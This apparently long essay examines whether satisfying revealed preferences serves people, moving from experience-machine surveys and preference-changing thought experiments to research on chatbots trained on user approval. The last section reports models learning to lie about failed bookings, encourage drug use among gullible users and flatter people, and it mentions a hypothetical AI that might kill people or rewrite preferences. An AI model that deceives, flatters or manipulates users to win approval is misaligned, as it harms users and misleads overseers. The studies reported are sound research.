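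The other kind is a choice after disclosure. If the businessman found out and cut his family out of his will, that would be some evidence that he had wanted real love. But once he knows, he can no longer choose ignorant contentment, so he might be rejecting only the misery of living with people he knows are lying. If he stayed, it might be because of the house or the grandchildren. A fair test would have to include an offer to erase his memory of the discovery.

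### What is cheap to stage

Nobody can build Nozick's machine. Bramble argued in 2016 that artificial intelligence was too primitive in its language, facial expressions and gestures to provide the pleasures of love and friendship. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this breaks the rules of the thought experiment, which stipulates that the machine works. That objection is fair if the question is what is good for people, but Bramble's point is relevant if the question is how hard a convincing fake would be to make. His claim about language is now the most outdated of the three.

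Kagan's case shows that an environment can be staged without machinery. The businessman's wife, children and colleagues have to keep up an act for decades, which may take as much effort as being fond of him. Deceiving the donor with a photograph takes almost no effort, because the donor lives far from the well, will never drink from it, and so would come across little evidence of the truth. The businessman would come across much more, since he sees his wife every day.

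Staging is probably easiest when people want something they can't easily check, such as the purity of a vitamin pill or the deletion of their personal data. An ordinary fraudster is intelligent enough to fake these. Staging is much harder for anything a person sees, uses or talks to every day.

### What people say they would choose

Nozick asked whether people would choose to enter an experience machine. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard instead asked people to imagine learning that they were already in one. In his story, quoted in Ross (2022), *A Response to The Experience Machine*, a Mr Smith comes to your door and explains that your brain "has been plugged by error into an experience machine". You can stay connected and have your memory of the conversation erased, or "go back to your real life". One version doesn't describe that life. In another you are a prisoner in a maximum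 security prison in West Virginia, and in a third you are a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, De Brigard put the question to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy.

Dan Weijers (*Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, 2013) gave first-year marketing and philosophy students one of seven scenarios, which included Nozick's original. Many who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that the scenario rules out, such as that it might break down, so Weijers wrote versions with fewer distractions. In the most heavily revised one, a stranger called Boris has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches, and nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. Students had to ignore the effects on everyone else and say what was "the best thing for Boris to do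 for himself".

*Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) presents newer surveys in which Americans recruited online considered entering a machine permanently. Life there would be "vastly more enjoyable" than normal life, but they would meet only enhanced copies of the people they knew. A second group also read that all their family and friends had already entered their own machines and would be permanently out of contact.

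| Survey | Who answered | The choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave the machine for a life not described | 54 percent |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave the machine for prison | 13 percent |
| De Brigard | 24 students | Leave the machine for riches in Monaco | 50 percent |
| Weijers | 79 students | Enter Nozick's machine | 84 percent |
| Weijers | About 80 students | Boris, much happier in the machine | 45 percent |
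| Rowland | 81 people online | Boris, equally happy either way | 90 percent |
| Weijers | 140 people online | Enter a machine for life | 58 percent |
| Weijers | 101 people online | The same, with family and friends already in machines | 32 percent |

De Brigard's groups were very small. The gap between 54 and 50 percent is one student.

### Reality or the status quo?

De Brigard's explanation is status quo bias, a tendency to prefer the way things are because they are that way. If people refused Nozick's machine because they valued reality, nearly all of them should want to leave a machine they are already in, but about half didn't. When De Brigard took the version that didn't describe life outside the machine and added that it was "not at all like" the life they knew, 59 percent chose to stay. On his account, people are attached to the life they have been living, whether or not it is real.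 He repeats the argument in *Reality Doesn’t Matter* (2025) and adds risk aversion as another cause.

There are good replies to De Brigard. Rowland notes that his scenario is still biased toward the status quo, which is now the machine. The effect is also smaller than the headline figures suggest. Support for the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's scenario and the Boris one, but Weijers attributes 16 of those points to cutting the distractions, 12 to asking about a stranger, and only the last 12 to making the status quo neutral.

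Rowland also replies that the answers fit people who value both pleasure and reality. Far more of De Brigard's students would stay in the machine to avoid prison than to avoid Monaco, which makes sense if they were weighing pleasure against reality. When Rowland made the pleasure equal in both lives, 73 out of 81 people chose reality for Boris. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that he didn't let them rate the two lives as equally good, but Rowland also asked for reasons, and only one of the 73 said it made no difference.

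*Nozick's experience machine thought experiment has many problems* (2018) raises a better objection, the "freebie problem", against a similar scenario by Eden Lin. If people can have reality without giving anything up, anyone who thinks there is even a small chance that it matters should choose it. Rowland's result therefore shows which option people prefer but not how much pleasure they would give up for it.

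Weijers's newer surveys give more detail about which parts of reality people want. Support for the machine rose from 42 to 68 percent when people's family and friends would be gone whichever option they chose. Weijers takes this to show that reality isn't all that good without family. I think it also supports step 3. A preference for your actual sister over an improved copy of her is a preference about the world, and once she was out of reach, choosing the machine no longer meant giving her up. Like the rats that took cocaine when there was no saccharin, people may settle for a fake mainly because the real thing isn't available.

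Whether the offer involves deception also matters. In an experiment by Hindriks and Douven (2018), 29 percent favoured the experience machine, but 53 percent favoured a pill that would give them pleasant experiences without changing how they perceived the world. A pill is also more familiar and less invasive than a tank, so the absence of deception may not explain the whole difference.

Baber (2008), in *The Experience Machine Deconstructed*, argues that none of this can test theories of well-being, because asking what people would choose already assumes that their preferences settle what is good for them. This objection doesn't matter to someone who only wants to know what people prefer. But the people surveyed answered questions about imaginary machines and made no actual choices, so the percentages don't measure revealed preferences.

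Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people filling in a questionnaire can't put themselves in the position of someone who really has to decide whether to enter the experience machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a calm respondent may judge more rationally. That may be right, but a calm judgement about value is a poor guide to what the same person would do if actually offered the machine. De Brigard's 2025 chapter points to real behaviour in virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning in simulated experiences, but those users know they are in a simulation and can log off.

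## Can a preference be satisfied by changing it instead of the world?

The businessman wanted his family to love him, but they only pretended to. Suppose they could instead have changed him so that he preferred a wife who only pretended to love him. His preference would then be satisfied under the strict definition, even if he knew all the facts.

Zinke starts from the possibility of satisfying a preference by changing it instead of the world. If Ann has a banana and would prefer an apple, you can give her an apple or get her to prefer the banana. If Ben is starving, you can give him food or, horribly, try to make him want to die. Preference utilitarians hold that an action is right if it maximises the total satisfaction of preferences. They usually assume that this means changing the world, but their principle doesn't require that, because only the total counts.

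### The pop star and the honeymoon

In some cases changing the preference seems right. Suppose your teenage daughter Ann longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice that lessons won't improve. Zinke suggests getting her interested in painting or sport, or perhaps introducing her to punk. Years later, Ann is planning her honeymoon with Ben. She wants to go to the mountains and he wants to go to the sea. They can afford only one trip and are determined to go together, so they can't both get what they want unless one of them changes preference.

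These cases show that it can be good to change a preference that nobody can satisfy. They don't show much about preferences that somebody could satisfy with more effort or money, which are the ones that matter when changing the preference would be easier. The methods in these cases are also gentle. A girl who takes up painting can find out whether she likes it, and she can still sing. If her parents had secretly given her a pill that erased the dream overnight, most people would think much worse of them, even though her preferences would match the facts just as well.

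### The preference adjustment machine

Zinke then imagines a machine that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and creates the strongest possible preference for everything that is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, Ann will passionately want it to be even. Once everybody has plugged in, they all want the world to be as it is, and no other arrangement could satisfy the same people's preferences more. A preference utilitarian who doesn't mind how preferences get satisfied therefore has to say that we should plug in and plug everyone else in as well.

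Zinke finds this hard to accept, and finds it no easier if the machine can only alter existing preferences and not add new ones.

*The Desire Machine* (Forrester, 2024) describes a very similar device and what life would be like after using it. You have minor brain surgery, go home, and want everything that happens. You no longer have any reason to change anything, so you sink into a "pitiable lethargy". Forrester points out that this is a worse problem for desire theories than Nozick's machine. A desire theorist can reject Nozick's machine because it doesn't give people what they want, but the desire machine does.

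### Preferences about preferences

One objection is that people don't want anyone to tamper with their preferences. Zinke very strongly prefers that no neuroscientist change her preference not to commit suicide today. This is a higher-order preference, a preference about which preferences to have or keep. If the machine has to violate millions of preferences like this one, perhaps it doesn't maximise satisfaction.

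Zinke replies that the machine can change the higher-order preferences first. Before it removes Ann's wish to be a pop star, it removes her wish that nobody interfere with that wish. If there is another wish above that one, it starts there. If the series of wishes never ends, it changes them all at once.

But Ann might prefer that nobody interfere with *this very preference*. There is no higher preference for the machine to remove first, and changing this one would violate it. Zinke accepts that the machine would have to violate this self-referential preference, if such preferences make sense. However, that would be only one violation, and satisfying all Ann's other preferences could outweigh it.

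The reply has a further problem. Suppose that on Monday Ann prefers that on Friday she still want to be a pop star, and on Tuesday the machine removes both this preference and her desire to be a pop star. On Friday she doesn't want to be a pop star, so what she preferred on Monday is not the case. By Zinke's definition, Monday's preference is unsatisfied, whichever the machine removed first. The reply therefore succeeds only if preferences stop counting once people no longer have them.

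Many philosophers think a preference stops counting once the person no longer has it. Heathwood (2024), in *From the Perspective of Prudence*, calls this a "concurrentist" theory. It holds that what is good for people is getting what they want while they still want it. The theory has the advantage of implying that a sixty-year-old has no reason to become a train driver just because he wanted to be one when he was six. But it also implies that anyone who can delete a preference can remove the reason it gave them to satisfy it.

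### Why satisfy existing preferences first?

Zinke suggests a rule that would give the right answers in all these cases. We should satisfy people's actual preferences, and change them only when satisfying them is impossible. Under this rule, Ann's parents may steer her away from pop music, but nobody has to enter the machine.

But a preference utilitarian has no reason to adopt the rule. Suppose giving Ann the apple would produce 5 units of satisfaction and making her adore the banana would produce 8. Under the rule, she should get the apple. If satisfaction is the only thing of value, though, making her adore the banana is better, and it can't matter which preference came first. Zinke thinks the real reasons for the rule concern autonomy, a person's identity, or being the author of one's own preferences. Those may be excellent reasons, but they add a second value to a theory that was supposed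 to have only one.

### Parfit's drug, counted three ways

Parfit gives a less fantastic example. Someone tells you that they are about to make your life go better, and injects you with an addictive drug. Every morning from then on, you wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. Neither the desire nor the injections feel pleasant or painful. The desire would become painful if you had to wait more than an hour, but you never do, because you have ample supplies. The rest of your life goes on as before. You have only a mild preference not to be an addict, because the drawbacks are just the nuisance of carrying the drug around and some dislike of the idea.

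A summative theory, as Parfit calls it, adds up all of a person's desires about their own life, giving a positive number to each fulfilled desire and a negative number to each unfulfilled one. Stronger desires get bigger numbers. Suppose each morning's desire counts for 10, so a year of them counts for 3,650, and your wish not to be an addict counts for 200 over the same year. The table also includes a pill that isn't in Parfit's example. The pill would make you as glad to be an addict as you were sorry before.

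| What the theory counts over a year | No drug | Drug | Drug and pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| All desires, fulfilled minus unfulfilled | 200 | 3,450 | 3,850 |
| Unfulfilled desires only | 0 | 200 | 0 |
| Global preferences only | 200 | −200 | 200 |

On the summative count, the injection makes your life enormously better, which Parfit finds implausible. If only unfulfilled desires matter, the morning desires make no difference, because you fulfil each one as soon as it arises. The only frustrated desire would be your wish not to be an addict.

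Parfit prefers to count only *global* preferences, which are about one's whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You took all those mornings into account when you formed your preference not to be an addict, so there is no need to count them again. Because you have that preference both before and after the injection, the drug makes your life worse.

Parfit argues against ignoring every desire that a person would prefer not to have, though doing so might seem simpler. He points out that people in agony intensely want not to be in that state, and would much prefer not to have that desire. If we ignored it, we would have to conclude that agony isn't bad for them.

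### What the global answer costs

Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, points out that counting only global preferences lets a weak desire override much stronger ones. For example, a severe religious upbringing might leave someone with a mild preference against certain innocent pleasures that they enjoy every day. It would be best if they could get rid of the preference, but if they can't, Heathwood thinks they should put up with it and enjoy the pleasures. A global theory implies that only this preference counts, even if it is irrational.

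It is also unclear what makes a preference global. Parfit once hoped to become a philosopher, which is a very large desire, but it wasn't about his whole life. An addict can also consider this morning's injection "as a whole", and if that makes the desire for it global, the theory has to count the desires it was supposed to exclude.

Heathwood also doubts the example, because it is hard to imagine strongly wanting something, knowing that you are getting it, still wanting it while you get it, and feeling no pleasure. If the injections are pleasant and harmless, the drug is much like a morning coffee, and nobody thinks a friend harms you by introducing you to coffee.

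The coffee comparison is good, but the claim about pleasure is less secure. In the dopamine experiments, rats could want food more without liking it more. Heathwood could reply that this kind of wanting isn't desire in the relevant sense. That reply would also remove Parfit's problem, because such cravings wouldn't count towards a person's good.

The pill shows a more serious weakness in Parfit's answer, which is that whoever can change your desire for breakfast may be able to change your global preferences too. In the last column of the table, your global preferences are exactly as satisfied as they were before anyone injected you. Parfit's answer therefore protects people from a drug that gives them cravings only if the drug doesn't also make them glad to have the cravings.

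### Do new satisfied preferences do any good?

In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) argues that, other things being equal, having a satisfied preference is exactly as good as not having the preference at all, a view he calls *antifrustrationism*. If he is right, there is no point in giving people desires in order to fulfil them. Satisfying the morning desires in Parfit's example, or Ann's new enthusiasm for the dinosaur's Tuesday, would add no value.

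This addresses only half of what Zinke's machine does. The machine also deletes unsatisfied preferences, and antifrustrationism gives no obvious reason to object to that. On this view, someone whose preferences had all been deleted would be as well off as someone who had everything they wanted, and better off than anyone with a single disappointment. Antifrustrationism also supports steering Ann away from pop music, but only because doing so would remove her dream, since her new love of painting would add nothing.

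Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, names the two sides of this dispute. The *proactive* view holds that people benefit from acquiring new desires that are satisfied, while the *reactive* view holds that they can benefit only from the satisfaction of desires they already have. Most people who reject the machine seem to want the reactive view. But Dietz tries several ways of turning it into a general theory and finds that all of them have significant drawbacks.

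### Replacing what someone loves

The preferences in these examples are mostly trivial, such as those about fruit, fish and injections. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagined a pill that would instantly make him stop caring about what mattered most to him, including his marriage to Sam, his family and friends, philosophy and mountain biking. He would then want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television.

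In *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, St. Jules (2024) changes the example so that the pill's new desires are more respectable. After taking it, Arneson would abandon everyone he knows and spend his days happily reading about science. He would have had a very good life without the pill, and nobody is deceiving him. But he would be even better off with it by every measure of how satisfied he is with his life, including how many of his desires are fulfilled. If satisfaction is all that matters, he should take the pill.

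St. Jules thinks that taking the pill could be worse for Arneson if he would rather keep his attachments. One objection is that people are often wrong about what is good for them. A teenager who refuses to save for old age, for example, is neglecting preferences he will have later. But the teenager will grow old whatever he does, whereas Arneson will have the preferences the pill would give him only if he takes it. If he refuses, those preferences will never exist, so they can't go unsatisfied.

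Someone could accept that the pill would be better for Arneson and still say that it is wrong to force it on him. St. Jules finds this odd, because it forbids us to do what is better for a person on that person's own behalf. Such a rule makes practical sense, since overriding people's consent usually makes things worse and destroys trust, but that doesn't explain why the pill seems bad for Arneson even when we are certain it will work.

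John Rawls made a related criticism in 1982. He wrote that if overall satisfaction is all that matters, people become "bare persons", who must be "ready to consider any new convictions and aims" and must even give up their attachments and loyalties when that promises more satisfaction. St. Jules asks whether we can cherish people we would leave for anything that raised our well-being. A father who would give up his children for a more satisfying hobby, if he could first stop loving them, doesn't seem to love them in the ordinary way now.

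But Rawls's criticism doesn't prove that the pill would make Arneson worse off, because a father can be right to refuse a better life for the sake of his children. St. Jules also accepts that some people may care more about their own well-being than about any particular attachment, and for them the pill might be fine. So the argument doesn't show that replacing attachments is always bad for people, and the answer depends heavily on whether we judge the new life by the old preferences or the new ones.

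### Before the change or after it?

Voorhoeve, in *Preference Change and Interpersonal Comparisons of Welfare* (2006), shows that both choices cause problems. He distinguishes *limited* preferences, which compare situations while the person's preferences stay the same, from *extended* preferences, which also cover what preferences to have. For Paul, a struggling artist, limited preferences cover whether he would like to work in a bank while still caring about art, and extended preferences also cover whether he would like to become a banker who cares only about banking.

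Voorhoeve puts numbers on them. The best outcome for Paul, by his present standards, is to be a successful artist who loves art, which scores 1. The worst is to be a struggling artist who wants to be a banker, which scores 0. Paul gives his present life 0.8, meaning he would be indifferent between it and a gamble with an 80 percent chance of the best outcome and a 20 percent chance of the worst. He gives the life of a successful banker with a banker's preferences only 0.3, but if he became that banker, he would consider it the best life possible and give it 1.

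If we judge each life by the preferences Paul would have in it, becoming a banker raises his welfare from 0.8 to 1, and helping him stay committed to art does him less good than turning him into a banker. This ignores Paul's actual preference about what kind of person to be. If we use his present preferences instead, the change lowers his welfare from 0.8 to 0.3. But if we keep using those preferences once he is a contented banker, we would have to say that turning him back into a struggling artist would do him good, although he would hate the idea.

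Averaging a person's preferences over time doesn't help much. If Paul was an artist for thirty years and has been a banker for ten, a weighted average could imply that evening classes in art appreciation would make him better off, even though he now sees no value in them.

Voorhoeve assumes that nobody coerced Paul or subverted his ability to think, since either might discredit what Paul later says about his life. But Voorhoeve's two methods conflict even when nobody has done anything wrong, so a ban on manipulation wouldn't resolve the conflict. He concludes that we should measure welfare by a list of goods that people with different values can all recognise, including whatever helps people keep or develop the preferences they want to have.

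The same difficulty arises for whole populations. Wei Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, quotes a question from an online forum: "wouldn't it be much easier to change peoples' preferences than the universe?" He imagines a superintelligent AI that aims to satisfy the preferences of everyone who ever exists. It might kill us all and create people who are easier to please, or just persuade us to like things as they are. If the AI counts only the people alive when it makes a decision, it has no reason to do this. But its goal will then change as people are born and die, so it would serve its present goal better by fixing the list of people now, and the preferences of whoever was alive on one arbitrary day would govern the future forever.

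Forrester considers a compromise in which people may change their desires only in ways that make them more coherent with one another. This would rule out entering the desire machine, which changes a person's desires too much. But it would also rule out growing up, because an adult's desires aren't a more coherent version of a five-year-old's. Another problem is that a person who wants nothing at all would count as coherent, since they have no desires that could conflict.

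Forrester answers that a desire can fit its object or fail to, much as fear fits something that could harm you. Satisfying a desire does you more good the more its object deserves to be wanted, so people who come out of the machine wanting every injustice in the world gain little when that desire is satisfied. This explains what is wrong with the machine, but it gives up much of the appeal of a desire theory, which was that a person's good depends only on what that person wants.

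### The case for accepting the change

One of Wei Dai's readers wasn't so worried about an AI that persuades us to be content, and pointed out that people have long been advised to learn to enjoy life as they find it. Heathwood makes a philosophical argument for this attitude. He thinks changing your desires to fit the world serves your self-interest just as well as changing the world to fit your desires.

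Heathwood argues against Dale Dorsey, who describes an Air Force pilot called Faith. She has long wanted to be an astronaut and could become one, but she could also take a pill that would make her prefer to remain a pilot. Dorsey thinks taking the pill would be imprudent, although he accepts that she would be equally well off either way. Heathwood asks how prudence could favour one option if both are equally good for her.

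Dorsey answers that an act can't justify itself. Faith would want to remain a pilot only because she had taken the pill, so that desire can't be a reason to take it. Heathwood replies with the example of Riesen, who is choosing between white and grey paint for his house. Riesen now prefers white. If he thought about it for longer, he would come to prefer grey, though not because he had learned anything, and he will be happy with whichever colour he picks. Dorsey's principle implies that it would be a mistake for him to keep thinking, which is very hard to believe.

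In another of Heathwood's cases, Steven is severely depressed and doesn't care what kind of weather he lives in. He will spend the rest of his life in Fargo, North Dakota, where it is cold. Either of two drugs would cure him completely, but one would make him prefer cold weather and the other warm. He should obviously take the one that makes him prefer the cold, even though the drug itself would create the preference that makes it the better choice.

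These cases refute the idea that we should ignore any preference that depends on what we choose. They don't refute Fehige, who can say that the other drug is worse because it would leave Steven with a frustrated preference for warm weather. They also involve very little loss, since Steven has no preference about the weather to give up and Riesen has only a slight preference for white paint, whereas Arneson would lose Sam.

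Heathwood accepts the conclusion in cases like Arneson's too. In his 2020 chapter, a billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you, along with a "complacency pill" that will gradually make you want them all. You can never go back. Heathwood believes you would be better off accepting, because the new life would fulfil far more of the desires you would have in it. He wouldn't accept the offer himself, and he doesn't think refusing it is irrational. He trusts the later desires because we already do so in ordinary life. If you have no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine but would love it once you did, it seems wrong to say that your usual dull dinner is better for you.

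So even the strongest defence of changing people's preferences separates what would be best for them from what they would choose, which is awkward for anyone who wants to serve people by satisfying their revealed preferences. Heathwood would decline the billionaire's offer, and Paul might choose art school because he knows that business school would make him want to be a banker. Such choices reveal which preferences people want to keep, but only if people can choose before the change. An observer who started recording the day after Parfit's injection would see someone who wanted the drug every morning, always got it, and never violated the weak axiom.

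## How capable must a chatbot be to win approval without helping?

Nobody has built Zinke's machine, but chatbot companies already adjust their products using records of what people approve of. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. The developer can then train the model further on people's reactions, such as thumbs-up ratings, votes between two answers to the same question, and return visits.

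Some of these reactions are choices in the economist's sense. On Arena, a public site that ranks chatbots (previously called Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a user sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for one over the other. Returning to a chatbot when it is easy to switch to a rival is also a choice. A thumbs-up is more like a survey answer, because the user usually sees only one reply. A chatbot can improve its results on all of these measures by helping people, but it may also be able to do so without helping them.

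### A small model and its simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct to earn thumbs-up ratings from simulated users. It has eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which was small even in 2024. In each round of training, the model answered the users' messages, a second language model supplied the users' ratings, and the researchers adjusted the first model to make well-rated answers more likely. The second model was usually another copy of Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

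In one setting, users wanted to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that they couldn't see. They tended to give the chatbot bad ratings if it mentioned the error. Within a few rounds of training, it began saying that the booking had gone through, or asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users were tempted to take drugs or steal, and the trained chatbot encouraged them. When users asked about politics, it agreed emphatically with whatever they seemed to believe.

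Most people probably wouldn't reward a chatbot for encouraging them to take drugs, so the researchers ran a version of the experiment in which only 2 percent of users did. The model learned to encourage drug use among those users and gave nearly everyone else sensible advice. It identified the 2 percent from descriptions of their character, which hinted that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. It could also identify them when the descriptions differed in other ways.

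None of this required the model to plan. It produced varied answers at random, and training made the well-rated ones more common, much as breeders can produce tame foxes without any fox trying to become tame. Because training did most of the searching for well-rated answers, the model didn't have to be very intelligent. Longer schemes may be harder to learn. When Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten steps, the process was unstable and harmful behaviour didn't increase much.

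Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters learned similar behaviour, so greater size didn't prevent the problem. Obvious safeguards worked only partly. When another model filtered out harmful conversations before training, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but instead steered people away from making them.

The main weakness of the experiment is that the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers. The experiment shows that a small model can learn to exploit a weakness in people's ratings, but not how common such weaknesses are. Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, which involved real people and found that training on human ratings could lead models to mislead the raters about factual and coding questions.

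### An update that testers liked

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. A sycophantic model tends to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. The updated model also fuelled people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*.

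OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra training signal. The company believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the launch, it gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI relied on the users' reactions and launched it. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days later.

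This is close to what we would expect from the simulated experiment. But the update also changed the model's memory and gave it fresher data, so the users who tried it may have liked those improvements rather than the flattery. OpenAI also hasn't shown that the thumbs-up and thumbs-down data alone would have caused the problem.

### Being told you were right

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested flattery separately from other changes. They first took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Forum users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but eleven leading models sided with the poster 51 percent of the time on average.

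The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot that either took their side or didn't. The flattering chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial ones do.

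Participants rated the flattering replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, and their stated likelihood of returning with similar questions was 13 percent higher. They also became more convinced that they were right and were 10 to 28 percent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship, with the smallest drop among those discussing their own quarrels. When participants wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 75 percent of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read flattering ones.

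Flattery of this kind takes little insight. A chatbot can tell a man he was right to skip his sister's wedding without considering why she was hurt, but a fair reply has to consider her side too. The flattering replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective.

Whether the flattering chatbot satisfied participants' preferences depends on what they wanted. Anyone who wanted only comfort presumably got it. But participants frequently called the chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", which suggests that many thought they were getting an impartial opinion. If they wanted one, they were like Sam with the spoonful of wasabi, because they liked what they thought they were getting but got something else.

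These results have limits. Participants said they would return, but nobody checked whether they did. In the real quarrels, nobody knows who was at fault, so the flattering chatbot may sometimes have been right. The experiments also had no neutral reply, because people often took neutral replies as approval, so it is unclear whether flattery raised approval or criticism lowered it.

### A reward for flattery or a penalty for criticism?

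*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, November 2026) helps answer this question because it compares three versions of GPT-5.4-mini, each given different instructions, with an ordinary version that had no special instructions. Two hundred people each discussed three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of the four versions.

The researchers also tested each version's general knowledge and its accuracy when a simulated user repeatedly pushed for a different answer. The table's last two columns show how many points higher people rated each version than the accurate one, on five-point scales.

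| Instructions to the model | General knowledge | Accuracy after pushback | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy before agreement | 53 percent | 82 percent | – | – |
| None | 54 percent | 60 percent | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Be supportive and criticise gently | 54 percent | 45 percent | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Agree even at the cost of accuracy | 54 percent | 9 percent | +0.81 | +0.52 |

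All four versions had about the same knowledge, so the differences in approval came from their instructions, not their ability. But people didn't rate the two flattering versions significantly higher than the ordinary one, even though the most flattering version gave up almost every correct answer under pressure. The ordinary version was already quite agreeable, matching users' stated views 72 to 80 percent of the time on tests where 50 percent would be neutral. Current chatbots may therefore already get most of the approval that flattery can win, at least in short conversations.

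The accurate version may also have lost approval because of its tone, which the instructions changed along with its willingness to disagree. Naveed and Fain can't separate the two effects. If tone was the main problem, a chatbot could be just as accurate and lose much less approval. The researchers also measured accuracy on different questions from the ones participants discussed, so participants weren't knowingly choosing wrong answers.

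In a second experiment, 198 people wrote emails, such as a complaint about noisy neighbours, and revised them using feedback from one of the four versions. An automated grader scored the emails on a five-point scale. Scores rose by an average of 0.3 points with revision, and the final scores were similar in all four groups. So the flattering versions helped people about as much as the accurate one, though a short email may be too easy a task to show a difference.

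### Handing over a decision

An experiment lasting a few minutes can miss how people feel about advice after they have acted on it. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. They used automated classifiers to look for conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, or lead them to hand over their moral judgements or act against their own values. For example, some users asked Claude what to text a romantic interest and appeared to send its replies word for word. Severe distortion of beliefs, the most common kind of severe case, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

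The researchers also examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of these effects got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Approval was well below average, though, when users showed signs of having actually handed over a judgement or acted against their values, often including regret. In the main sample, people who had sent messages Claude drafted wrote things like "it wasn't me". But when users had come to believe something false, approval stayed above average.

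People who don't know they are wrong, like Kagan's businessman, have no reason to complain. The low ratings from people with regrets are less informative than they look, because the researchers identified many of those cases by signs of regret. Still, the contrast shows that a thumbs-up can depend heavily on what the user has had time to find out.

Sharma and colleagues couldn't see how the same users would have rated a different reply. Someone who asks for a script and gets a good one may reasonably feel that the chatbot has helped. The researchers acknowledge that the ratings might reflect a robust desire to defer to others.

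Instead of training directly on raw ratings, many developers use a preference model, which learns to predict which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They had it choose the best of up to 32 answers to each of 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering replies. Its choices were about as disempowering as answers picked at random, so it didn't share the clear bias in users' ratings, but it didn't correct for that bias either.

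### Emojis and rankings

Style has helped some less capable models compete with more capable ones in Arena's rankings. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, wondered why GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap model, was doing so well. Its *Does style matter?* (2024) adjusted the rankings for answer length and for formatting such as headings and lists. GPT-4o-mini and another small model, Grok-2-mini, then fell below many larger models.

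Arena later extended the analysis to tone and emojis. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64 percent of the time. When Arena adjusted its rankings for these features, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick dropped, while the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose. This evidence is observational, and good answers might also tend to be cheerful.

The Llama case is more like an experiment because Meta had two versions of the model. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the experimental version came second in the rankings, and that users noticed the public version lacked its expressive, emoji-filled style. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes the site's operators, who said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the experimental version "to optimize for human preference". He also quotes Mark Zuckerberg,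 Meta's chief executive, who said it was "relatively easy" for his team to tune a version that could be near the top. The public version, which had no such tuning, ranked lower.

*From Lists to Emojis* reports that biasing less than 1 percent of the data could be enough to produce a significant bias towards particular formats. But Llama 4 Maverick was a capable model even without emojis, and so were its rivals. These cases show only that style can decide a close contest, not that a charming but useless chatbot would win.

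### Approval for real help

The same votes also contain good evidence that people reward ability. *Estimating Consumer Preferences for LLMs* (Caoui, 2025) treats Arena votes as revealed preferences and estimates how much people value different features of an answer. Voters favoured models that scored well on tests of knowledge, whatever the topic of their question. Caoui also estimated how much the average user gained from new models between July 2024 and July 2025. Greater intelligence accounted for 61 percent of the gain, and the rest came from features such as tone, readability and formatting.

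The proportions depended on the task. Intelligence accounted for 71 percent of the gain in coding, while tone and presentation accounted for 44 to 47 percent in practical guidance, which includes everyday advice. These estimates are preliminary, and Caoui infers a model's intelligence from measures such as test scores. Not everything under presentation counts as cheating, because a clearer explanation is often a better one. More worryingly, voters strongly disliked tentative answers, so a chatbot may win more approval by picking one answer and sounding sure, even when the honest answer is "it could be either".

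People may reward help mainly when they can recognise it, which would explain the difference between coding and advice. A programmer can run the code and see whether it works, but someone who leaves a partner on a chatbot's advice never sees how staying would have gone. Staging was also easiest when people wanted something they couldn't check.

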